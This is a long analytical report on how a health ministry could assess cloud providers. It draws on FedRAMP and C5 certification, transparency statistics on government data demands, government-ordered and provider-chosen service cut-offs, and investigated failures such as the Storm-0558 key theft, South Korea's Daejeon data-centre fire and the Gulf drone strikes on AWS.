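A former reviewer told ProPublica that the two firms Microsoft hired as assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such warnings in confidence, because it knew they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, says that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for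 professional auditors and that they should report problems formally in their findings.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft to start again. The Justice Department, which had used the product for more than three years, sided with Microsoft. A new FedRAMP team tried again in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

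FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report about unknown risks. According to the team's summary, it did so because a refusal would affect agencies that already used the service. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible, has met the conditions, and never received the team's negative finding. It also says that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large service and that agencies' chief information officers can get the complete file through FedRAMP.

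The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, though none of this proves that it was insecure. A buyer who saw only the public listing would have assumed that the reviewers had been able to judge its security. American agencies could at least ask for the cover report, but a foreign ministry considering Bidder B would probably see only the listing.

The timing of the review did as much damage as the missing diagrams. Agencies could use the product while it was being reviewed, so refusing it became harder each year, until the reviewers felt they could not refuse it. A health ministry can avoid this by finishing its assessment before any hospital depends on the service.

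The Justice Department barred foreigners from maintaining its systems, but learned from ProPublica in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to service them. Microsoft concedes that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told department officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice. An auditor who checks a provider's written description can easily miss what it leaves out, so the ministry should ask each bidder directly where its support staff are.

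### Evidence that a machine can check

In March 2025 the US government announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the programme. Under the old process, providers described each control in prose. Under 20x, they show that they achieve a smaller set of outcomes, called Key Security Indicators. For each indicator, FedRAMP asks providers in *Key Security Indicators* to state which resources they will check, which checks are automated and how often they run, and which checks still need a person. In the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the evidence had to be readable by both people and software.

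This could fix the sampling problem. An old file might state that administrators log in with two factors and include a few screenshots. A 20x provider can run a daily script that checks all its administrator accounts and flags any without two-factor login.

However, the provider designs the script. In its lessons from the pilot, FedRAMP praises this freedom for sparing security teams "checkbox compliance", but the freedom also makes providers harder to compare. A script that skips a forgotten group of accounts can report success every day even if those accounts are insecure. Automation would not have settled the argument over GCC High either, because no script can confirm that data stays encrypted along its whole route if nobody has mapped it.

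FedRAMP's consolidated rules date only from 24 June 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP now calls its decisions certifications and sorts them into classes A to D, with D equivalent to the old high level. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certification under the full rules. Seven products had the entry-level Class A, nearly 100 had begun the process, and none had reached Class D, so there is not yet evidence that 20x works for the kind of data that GCC High holds. Class A can also rest on an existing SOC 2 report, according to the audit firm Schellman, so a government label may partly repeat a private auditor's work.

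FedRAMP has fewer people to review all this. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen staff left and a yearly budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. The GSA now says the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, rather than to decide whether a service is secure enough. Like C5's customers, American agencies therefore largely have to judge the risk themselves, and ProPublica reported that they often lack the staff for thorough reviews.

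### Software flaws between two audits

The French technology site Clubic reported that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Suppose a ministry is choosing a provider that November, and Bidder A's latest Type 2 report covers 2025. The report would show how A patched its systems when flaws appeared at less than half the present rate, and a team that kept up then may have fallen behind since. Providers often cover the months after the audit period with a letter from management, unchecked by any auditor, stating that nothing important has changed.

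A clean sample is also less reassuring when the workload is larger. If A had 1,000 patches to install in 2025 and missed 2% of them, it left 20 uninstalled. With 2,000 patches and the same miss rate, it would leave 40 uninstalled, but a sample of 25 patches would be as likely as before to include none of them.

A raw count of recorded flaws exaggerates the danger, since attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, by the security firm VulnCheck's estimate. How fast a provider fixes those few matters far more than how many patches it installs. FedRAMP's 2026 rules move toward this by having providers weigh whether attackers can exploit a flaw, whether they can reach it from the internet and how much harm it could do. Quarterly check-ins also replace the yearly rush of reporting, according to Schellman. A ministry outside the United States could include a similar requirement in its contract by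 having the provider report each month how long it took to fix flaws that attackers were already using.

### Reading the source code

Few auditors read a provider's source code. The deepest inspection on public record was of Huawei's telecoms equipment. In 2010 the company opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with high security clearances examined its products for flaws and hidden functions. Huawei paid for the centre, but British intelligence guided its technical work, and from 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British cyber security official reported on it every year.

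The inspectors could read the source code Huawei's programmers wrote, but network equipment runs a compiled version of that code. Huawei's process for compiling it was so untidy that the inspectors could not reliably reproduce that version, so they could not be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

The inspectors also found poor workmanship. The board's 2019 report describes base-station software with 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. If someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every affected copy. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but an attacker could use them regardless. From 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment. After years of privileged access, the inspectors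 knew a good deal about how carefully Huawei worked, but they could not rule out a flaw that somebody had planted and disguised as an ordinary mistake.

Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks largely because of the company's chip supply, rather than its code. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from important chip technology, and officials no longer trusted what it would use instead.

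A cloud service would be even harder to inspect this way. Huawei's customers installed new versions occasionally, but the components in a service like S3NS change every day. The provider also compiles and runs the software on its own machines, so an inspector would need access to that process as well as the code.

### Compelled access in an audit

C5 has four criteria on government demands for data. Qualified staff must check the legal basis of each demand. The provider must tell the customer promptly, unless the law forbids it or there are clear signs that someone is using the service illegally. It may disclose data only if its legal review finds that it must, and then only the data the demand covers.

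Bidder B could meet all four criteria and still give patient records to an American court, because the criteria allow disclosure under a valid warrant. An auditor can confirm that B has lawyers and a procedure for handling demands, and can review any past demands B is allowed to show. The auditor's sample would probably never include a secret order to B's parent company. The audit is therefore useful evidence that B would resist a careless or excessive demand, but little evidence of how it would respond to a lawful one.

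C5 deals with jurisdiction mainly through disclosure. The 2020 version requires the provider to state which courts have authority over it, and C5:2026 extends this to any parent company, as heise online reports. The BSI covers control in a separate catalogue, C3A, published in 2026. According to cloudmagazin (2026), C3A presupposes C5 compliance and assesses whether customers could manage their data and processes independently if the relationship broke down. heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* describes criteria that require the provider to be free of non-EU jurisdiction and all staff with access to its operating equipment to be EU citizens living in the EU. In heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*, the trade body CISPE objects that C3A does not protect against American laws and entrenches dependence on the largest companies.

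Alongside the first criterion on government demands in the C5 catalogue, the BSI tells customers to assess the risk of such demands themselves and to start using the service only once they consider that risk tolerable. It does not claim that a C5 report alone is enough to make this judgment.

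## The record of government demands and service cut-offs

A ministry can start assessing the risk of government demands by reading the providers' transparency reports. These cover only demands for data, so it has to find the record of cut-offs in news reports and court cases.

### What the hyperscalers report

Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement demands about consumer accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. It rejected 20.6% of them and found no data for another 13%. It disclosed only records such as names and IP addresses in response to 61%, and disclosed content, meaning what the customer had written or stored, in response to about 5%.

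Enterprise customers, which include governments and schools as well as companies, account for under 1% of the demands. The table combines three half-yearly summaries from Microsoft.

| Law enforcement demands for enterprise data | July–Dec 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 173 | 168 | 190 |
| Nothing disclosed (rejected, withdrawn, redirected to the customer or no data) | 107 | 95 | 96 |
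| Only other records disclosed | 40 | 46 | 49 |
| Content disclosed | 26 | 27 | 45 |
| Content disclosed to US authorities | 20 | 23 | 31 |
| Non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US authorities | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Content disclosures rose sharply in late 2025, but the numbers are so small that a few large investigations could explain the rise as easily as weaker resistance to government demands. Microsoft says that none of the five foreign customers affected in late 2024 was in the EU or the neighbouring EFTA countries. One customer in those countries was affected in each half of 2025, and Microsoft describes the one in the first half as a contractor for the US government.

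Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* puts disclosures of foreign enterprise content to US law enforcement at 0.008% of all the demands the company receives. The figure is so low partly because most of those demands concern Hotmail, Xbox and other personal accounts. The eight foreign customers in the table equal about 2.2% of the 358 enterprise demands in 2025. Neither percentage measures the health ministry's own risk, which would require knowing how many foreign governments Microsoft serves. Microsoft also says that no cross-border disclosure involved a public-sector customer, which agrees with what Carniaux told the French senators.

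According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* page, as of June 2025 the company had not disclosed to the US government any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States since it began reporting this figure in 2020. The page does not give a total for all types of demands.

Police usually want emails and documents, which Microsoft hosts for many offices, while AWS mainly rents out servers and storage, so Amazon's cleaner record doesn't show that it resists demands harder than Microsoft. Microsoft's record on Azure, its closest equivalent to AWS, is almost as clean. It disclosed no enterprise customer's Azure content in late 2024 or late 2025. In the one case in early 2025, an attacker had created the data and the customer agreed to the disclosure. If the ministry chooses Bidder B, its staff email will therefore probably be more exposed to American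 police than the servers that train its diagnostic model.

Google reported 236,520 government requests in the first half of 2024, about 19 times as many as in late 2009, the first period covered by its *Global requests for user information*. It disclosed some data in 82% of cases, up from 60% in late 2016. The other 18% includes requests for which Google had nothing to disclose, so it is not a refusal rate. ITIF's 2024 paper used figures for late 2022, when Google disclosed data in 79% of 192,408 requests and Microsoft rejected about 24% of the requests it received. Google has since corrected its late 2022 total to 192,442.

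Google has counted government requests for enterprise data separately since 2020, starting with 282 requests for the second half of 2019 (Chavez, 2020, *Providing transparency into government requests for enterprise data*).

Governments demand data from AI companies too. OpenAI received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. If doctors type patients' details into a chatbot, the ministry has to count the chatbot's operator among the companies that could receive an order.

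### European and Chinese providers

Several European providers publish reports, but not all for the same purpose. Deutsche Telekom's *Transparency matters to us* deals mainly with the surveillance of telecoms connections. The French hosting company Platform.sh reports on demands for customers' data, and lists US national security letters and CLOUD Act orders among those it may receive. OVHcloud, which won part of the Commission's tender, reports orders from authorities in EU member states under the EU's Digital Services Act (*OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*). That count doesn't cover orders from countries outside the EU.

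OVHcloud has received at least one government demand for data, a Canadian order to produce data held abroad for a national security investigation. In September 2025, Justice Heather Perkins-McVey refused to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. OVHcloud asked for a judicial review, arguing that it would have to choose between criminal liability in Canada and in France. It has since said it will contest charges over the order. It wants Canada to use the mutual legal assistance treaty, and says the French authorities would process a request under the treaty within weeks.

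This is a warning about Bidder A, because European ownership did not protect OVHcloud from a foreign court's demands. But the company appears to have risked prosecution rather than comply, which is better evidence of its resolve than a contract term would be.

The Chinese providers Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud are not widely known to publish regular counts of the government demands they receive. This does not show that Beijing makes many demands, but it leaves buyers without figures to compare. Even a published count would be hard to trust, because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to keep their cooperation secret.

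### What the counts leave out

American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands and after a delay. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which includes section 702. These orders affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, an average of at least 67 accounts per order. One person may have several accounts, but this is still far more than the five foreign enterprise customers in the criminal figures for the same six months.

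Microsoft's enterprise summaries exclude these orders, and its FISA figures do not separate enterprise accounts from personal ones. The ministry therefore cannot tell whether any of the 33,500 accounts belonged to a government, or whether Microsoft has ever had to keep its promise to challenge such a demand.

Britain also requires companies to report orders in bands of 500. Microsoft reports that Britain sent it between 500 and 999 orders for content under the CLOUD Act agreement in the first half of 2025, but its report does not indicate whom they concerned. ITIF therefore slightly overstates the restriction when it complains that British law prevents companies from publicising the requests they receive.

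Gag orders can also keep a customer from learning about individual demands. In late 2025, secrecy orders came with 32% of US legal demands to Microsoft, 1,823 in all. Microsoft includes these demands in its totals, so the totals can be right even when an affected customer doesn't know about a demand. Microsoft can tell the customer once an ordinary secrecy order expires, but US law never lets it reveal a FISA order. If the ministry asks B whether anyone has demanded its records, B may give the same answer either way.

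The companies also count enterprise customers differently. Microsoft includes customers with more than 50 seats (user licences) or an Azure subscription. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* also uses the 50-seat rule for office software, but counts a Google Cloud account only if the customer pays by offline invoice. Neither company's enterprise figures would include a clinic with 20 mailboxes. Google's *Requests for User Information* explains that its account totals can count the same account twice or include an account that does not exist.

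Google and Anthropic both count preservation requests separately. These requests require a company to keep a copy of an account's data while an authority seeks a court order. Google leaves them out of its total because it discloses nothing at that stage, but a customer who planned to delete the data might well want to know about the request.

ITIF wants governments and providers to agree on a common template, which would make the refusal rates comparable. The template would help buyers more if it also required each provider to list public-sector customers separately and state how many it has.

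### How much a reported zero can prove

A buyer can turn a zero like Amazon's into a rough upper limit on the risk. Call one customer served for one year a customer-year. Suppose every customer-year carries the same chance *p* of a disclosure, and that each is independent of the others. The chance of no disclosures in *n* customer-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

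(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no disclosures in 10,000 customer-years (an invented number), the bound is 0.03% a year, or about 0.3% over a ten-year contract. That seems negligible for one ministry, but a government that puts 300 public bodies on the service for ten years has 3,000 customer-years of exposure. At the bound, its chance of at least one disclosure would be about 59%.

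Because of secrecy, the calculation's first assumption, that the provider reports every disclosure, does not hold. If the provider could report only half of its disclosures, the bound would double to 0.06%. If it could report none of a certain kind, a reported zero would give no bound for that kind. This probably applies to FISA orders. AWS's statement refers to the US government as a whole, but a company that is allowed to report FISA orders only in bands could hardly publish an exact zero that included them.

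Customers also differ in how much they interest intelligence agencies. Most of the 10,000 customer-years might belong to retailers and software firms that no agency cares about. If only 100 belong to foreign ministries, the record supports an upper bound of about 3% a year for ministries, a hundred times weaker than the bound for all customers. A provider could lower the overall bound by signing up thousands more retailers, without making any ministry safer.

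Politics can also change the risk for many customers at once, for example if Washington decided to pursue European health data. The cautious approach is therefore to treat each year as one observation. Five years without a disclosure would then be compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a yearly chance of up to 45% that some customer's data is disclosed.

Amazon's record is good evidence that ordinary American criminal cases rarely reach foreign organisations' servers at AWS. But it would be reckless to use the 0.03% figure to estimate the chance of an intelligence operation against a cabinet office.

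### Cut-offs that governments ordered

Cut-offs become known when a customer complains or a journalist finds out, so nobody can calculate how often they happen from the public cases. These cases are more useful for seeing who makes the decision and how long customers have to react.

In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and the US government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never suspended services to the court itself.

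Either way, Khan lost the account. It is less clear whether Microsoft acted alone or the court agreed to the step to protect everyone else's service. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to fight any order to suspend its European cloud operations, but that promise would not obviously cover this case, because the sanctions named a person and did not order Microsoft to shut down a cloud. The court prepared for more serious disruption. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

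The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two AI models in June 2026 affected far more people. It came three days after the company launched one of them, and it barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using either, according to Mondaq. Anthropic said the government gave no details of its concern in the letter, and called the matter a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. By November it had released newer versions of both models.

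Microsoft could disconnect one prosecutor because it knew which mailbox was Khan's, whereas Anthropic had to cut off its American customers along with the foreign ones. A provider that identifies its users well can keep a cut-off narrow, but the same knowledge makes it easier for a government to single out one ministry. Anthropic's model was only three days old, so customers had had little time to build anything on it. The cut-off would have caused much more trouble for a hospital that had relied on the model for a year.

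### Cut-offs that providers chose

Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy falls somewhere between a government-ordered cut-off and a voluntary one. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for the services. Microsoft restored them before the court ruled, and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Nayara had meanwhile turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider.

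Microsoft does a great deal of business in the EU and may have had good reasons to be careful. But its quick reversal suggests it had more freedom to decide than the suspension implied. Criteria that cover only a provider's home government would also have missed this risk, because Nayara's provider was American and the pressure came from the EU. An Indian ministry would have grounds to ask a European bidder the same questions that European ministries ask American ones.

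Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit was much more clearly its own choice. In August 2025, the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, with many of the recordings held in the Netherlands. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. In September it said it had found evidence for parts of the report and had switched off certain storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept other Israeli contracts, including work on cyber security.

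Israeli officials said the decision did not damage the military's operations. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use AWS instead. The customer had an army's resources and about seven weeks to prepare between the first report and the announcement.

In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave the American social network Parler little more than a day's notice before suspending it, saying Parler had failed to remove posts inciting violence. Parler sued, claiming that the motive was political, but a judge refused to order AWS to take it back. The site was offline for about a month while it found another host.

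A hospital could not wait a month. The ministry can reduce the risk of suspension if its contract with B limits the grounds for suspending the service and requires long notice. These terms would help much less against a government order, because B could hardly keep the service running for six months after its parent was forbidden to support it.

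## Investigated failures of security and continuity

A hospital can lose its cloud service or have its confidential data exposed without a government order or any decision by the provider. Since 2023, intruders, a fire, a software fault and a war have caused such losses for cloud customers. In a few cases, investigators or the provider have published enough detail to compare what went wrong with the criteria governments use.

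### How one stolen key opened government mailboxes

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of officials who managed American relations with China, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, blamed a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and linked it to the Chinese government (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024).

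When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token that identifies the user. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the service accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens in other people's names.

Two safeguards should have made that key useless. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year the company stopped replacing its consumer keys after a large outage linked to the manual replacement process. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but Microsoft had started to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that told them apart. As a result, the key could open essentially any Exchange Online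 mailbox.

Storm-0558 was selective in its targets. Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. Four of the organisations were government bodies outside the United States. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that logged access to individual mail items, and its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual patterns. They told Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the tokens were forged. Few if any other victims had bought those logs. When the Commerce Department asked for its past records, Microsoft could not supply the detailed ones because it had never collected them. A health ministry that bought Bidder B's cheapest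 licence might have no way to find out who had read its mail, so it should ask which logs the price includes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other providers. Google records each token it issues where possible, so it can recognise one it did not issue. Amazon gives each customer separate keys, which limits what a thief can access with a stolen key. These descriptions come from Google and Amazon, which had reason to present their systems favourably. The findings about Microsoft are firmer because many rest on the company's own admissions.

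The board also objected to what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023, the company announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of this, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Customers who trusted the announcement would have believed for six months that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

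The board found that US compliance rules, including FedRAMP's, did not consistently require sound handling of such keys, so checking a provider's certification would have given little warning.

Microsoft cancelled the key and fixed the flaw within weeks. A later progress report (Microsoft, 2025) describes more lasting changes, which correspond closely to the errors of 2023. Microsoft moved its signing keys into protected hardware that replaces them automatically, and a single piece of software now checks 90% of the business tokens for its own applications. Its engineering teams are adopting a rule to keep security logs for at least two years.

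The wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative, is harder to judge because Microsoft sets the objectives and assesses its own progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having met their target, three as near completion and twelve as having made significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, so another ten may be further behind if the total has not changed. The board wanted the US cyber security agency, CISA, to check every year which providers use the board's recommended practices and to publish the answers, including any refusals. That would help a foreign ministry, which has little power to check for itself.

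### Supervisors who could not follow the work

Only US citizens with security clearances may access the Defense Department's most sensitive data. Yet ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, supervised the work. They often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing, and some were former soldiers with little coding experience.

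ProPublica found that Microsoft had devised the arrangement to satisfy defence officials who were worried about its foreign staff. As with GCC High, Microsoft says it told the government. But ProPublica obtained the company's 2025 security plan for the department, and it did not mention Microsoft's operations in China or any foreign engineers.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems". Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, but would not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them or whether it would keep the escorts. The department called for an audit, and in September 2025 it banned suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and told them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. The record-keeping rule implies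 that some foreign engineers may still work on the systems, so the new rules are narrower than Hegseth's statement.

It is not publicly known whether anyone misused the access. The weakness was still serious, because an escort who can't read a script may watch an engineer run it without realising that it copies a database. The escorts would pass a check of their citizenship and clearances, which auditors can verify from documents.

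CADA's level 2 would have ruled out this arrangement because it bars support from abroad. SecNumCloud would be more vulnerable because it allows such support under supervision, and so depends on the supervisors' competence. The health ministry could test their competence by picking ten past maintenance sessions and asking the supervisor to explain what each command did. It could also ask how often supervisors have stopped a session.

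### The fire in South Korea's state data centre

On 26 September 2025, a fire at a data centre in Daejeon belonging to the National Information Resources Service, a state body, shut down hundreds of South Korean government systems. These included the system through which hospitals and laboratories report infectious diseases. The country's auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings a year later, and Financial News' *BAI* (2026) gives the details.

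After a 2022 fire at another data centre, the service decided to move its lithium batteries from the computer rooms to a basement to prevent a similar fire. The contractors illegally subcontracted the work to firms that were not registered for electrical construction. Those firms began dismantling the racks without fully cutting the power, and the auditor presumes that sparks between two racks started the fire. Five months before the fire, an official had refused the fire agency's request to inspect the building because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

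Services took 95 days to return fully to normal. The auditor estimated the damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the centre's first estimate.

The fire destroyed 96 systems, and Tom's Hardware reports that 95 of them had backups. But a backup can't restore a service until there are servers and software to run it. Asia Business Daily reported that critical systems had no means of immediate recovery and that only 352 systems had remote backup. A week after the fire, staff had restored 110 of the 647 affected systems.

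The one system without a backup was G-Drive, where officials kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, all of which the fire destroyed.

Poor planning made the delay worse. The service had not set target recovery times based on each system's importance, so it started with the most badly damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

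Amazon's outage began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, in the Northern Virginia region. Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into network addresses. One program regularly creates a new plan of those addresses, and three copies of a second program apply the plans.

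One of the copies was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had installed a later one. The slow copy overwrote the later plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one the slow copy had just applied. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the damage.

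Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had too large a backlog to make progress, and the company had no established procedure for recovering it. Servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), which drew on outside monitoring, put the disruption at over 15 hours and found that it affected services including Slack and Snapchat. Amazon's account reports no permanent loss of customers' data.

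Some customers outside Virginia were also affected. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one kind of login could not query Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. For nearly three hours, customers could not open support cases. A ministry with all its data in Frankfurt could therefore have met all its location rules and still had problems. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed.

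Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 impaired one zone in Bahrain and disabled two of the three in the Emirates at once. Recovery plans that relied on several zones therefore failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. A second zone in Bahrain went down in April, taking the whole region offline.

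The design works well against independent failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two zones has a 1% chance of a long failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Adding a 0.1% chance of one event that disables both, such as a war, raises the total to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event, and a third or fourth zone in the same city adds little protection against a war.

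Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The company promised customers of the Bahrain region another update in early 2027. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

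A customer that obeyed a rule to keep every copy in Bahrain would have had nothing left on AWS to restore. CADA's location rules are less dangerous because they cover the whole EU, so a ministry in Estonia could keep a copy in Portugal. A small country that writes its own rule should allow at least one encrypted copy abroad.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. If that was the reason, the provider's nationality helped make it a target, although Iran also struck Gulf states more generally because they host American bases. None of the governments' written criteria covers whose enemies a provider might attract.

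### Questions that would have exposed the weaknesses

| Failure | Question for the provider | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online | How old is your oldest valid signing key, and what can it open? | List of keys with their dates and scope |
| Digital escorts | Can the supervisor tell what the engineer is doing? | Explanation of real maintenance sessions |
| Daejeon | How quickly can you run our top-priority systems from another site? | Timed result of a full recovery test |
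| Amazon outage | Which functions here stop if another region fails? | Map of dependencies, and a test with that region cut off |
| Gulf strikes | Which of our data has no copy outside the region? | Inventory of copies, and a restore from the distant one |

Hindsight makes these questions look more obvious than they were. A ministry in 2022 could have sent Microsoft many sensible questions without asking about the age of its consumer keys. Questions about Amazon's software would probably not have uncovered a fault that its own engineers had missed. The question about dependencies is more realistic because it is about what happens when something breaks and does not require anyone to predict how.

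The Daejeon failure was the easiest to catch in advance. A recovery test would have shown that critical systems could not restart quickly, and an inventory would have shown that G-Drive had no second copy. C5 already has criteria for fire protection and backup testing. A ministry that runs its own data centre should meet the same criteria as a commercial bidder.

### Domestic ownership and scale as protection

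The failure at the Daejeon centre destroyed more government data than any other failure here is known to have destroyed, although the centre would have scored very well on a test of ownership. The state owned it, and no foreign parent could give it orders. Private European ownership doesn't guarantee that data is safe either. A fire in March 2021 destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg, and some customers lost data because their backups were on the same site.

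The Daejeon fire weakens the broad claim that a service is safe because it is domestic, since the security zone that kept strangers away from the servers kept out fire inspectors too. Supporters of domestic providers could fairly reply that they are worried about foreign governments compelling access or ordering cut-offs, and the fire is not evidence against them on either point.

The evidence gives somewhat more support to the claim that hyperscalers are safe because they are big. Comparing Amazon's 15 hours with Daejeon's 95 days makes Amazon look better than it should, because a software fault leaves the machines intact. The strikes in the Gulf are a closer comparison with the fire, and Amazon had still not restored full service there after six months. Its size helped mainly by giving customers other regions to move to. It helped customers much less if they had no copy elsewhere and could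 not make one in time.

A mistake at a larger provider can also affect more people. Microsoft has far more security engineers than Bidder A could hire, but intruders used just one of its keys to open mailboxes on several continents. A break-in at Bidder A would expose only its own customers, though Bidder A might take longer to notice it.

For the health ministry, the most useful protection may be a tested copy of its essential systems, kept with a second, unrelated company. This would cost more, and each extra copy gives thieves another place to steal patient records or the diagnostic model's weights. But it would help if A had a fire or B released a faulty update, whereas choosing a provider of the right nationality would not.

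### Why some failures never become cases

The Exchange Online intrusion became public because one customer, the State Department, had bought the right logs and written a good rule for detecting suspicious activity in them. If Storm-0558 had not targeted the State Department, the intrusion could have gone on for much longer. Bidder A has fewer customers, and probably none with a comparable security team. A clean history is therefore weaker evidence of security for A than it would be for Microsoft, and comparing providers by their number of known incidents would unfairly favour small firms.

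Providers also decide much of what the public learns about outages. AWS promises to publish a summary when an event affects customers broadly and significantly and meets certain technical criteria, such as a total power failure. By July 2026 it had listed 18 events since 2011, none in the Gulf, though it promises a summary only after an issue is closed. At least 11 of the 18 were in Northern Virginia. A buyer might sensibly ask not to depend on that region, but can't calculate a failure rate from the list, because it leaves out smaller outages and doesn't show how much work each region handles.

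Independent investigations are even rarer. The US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone networks. South Korea's auditor could investigate the Daejeon centre thoroughly because it was a public body, but the auditor would have much less power over a foreign hyperscaler. The public evidence on data lost in the Gulf strikes comes mainly from Amazon's own notices.

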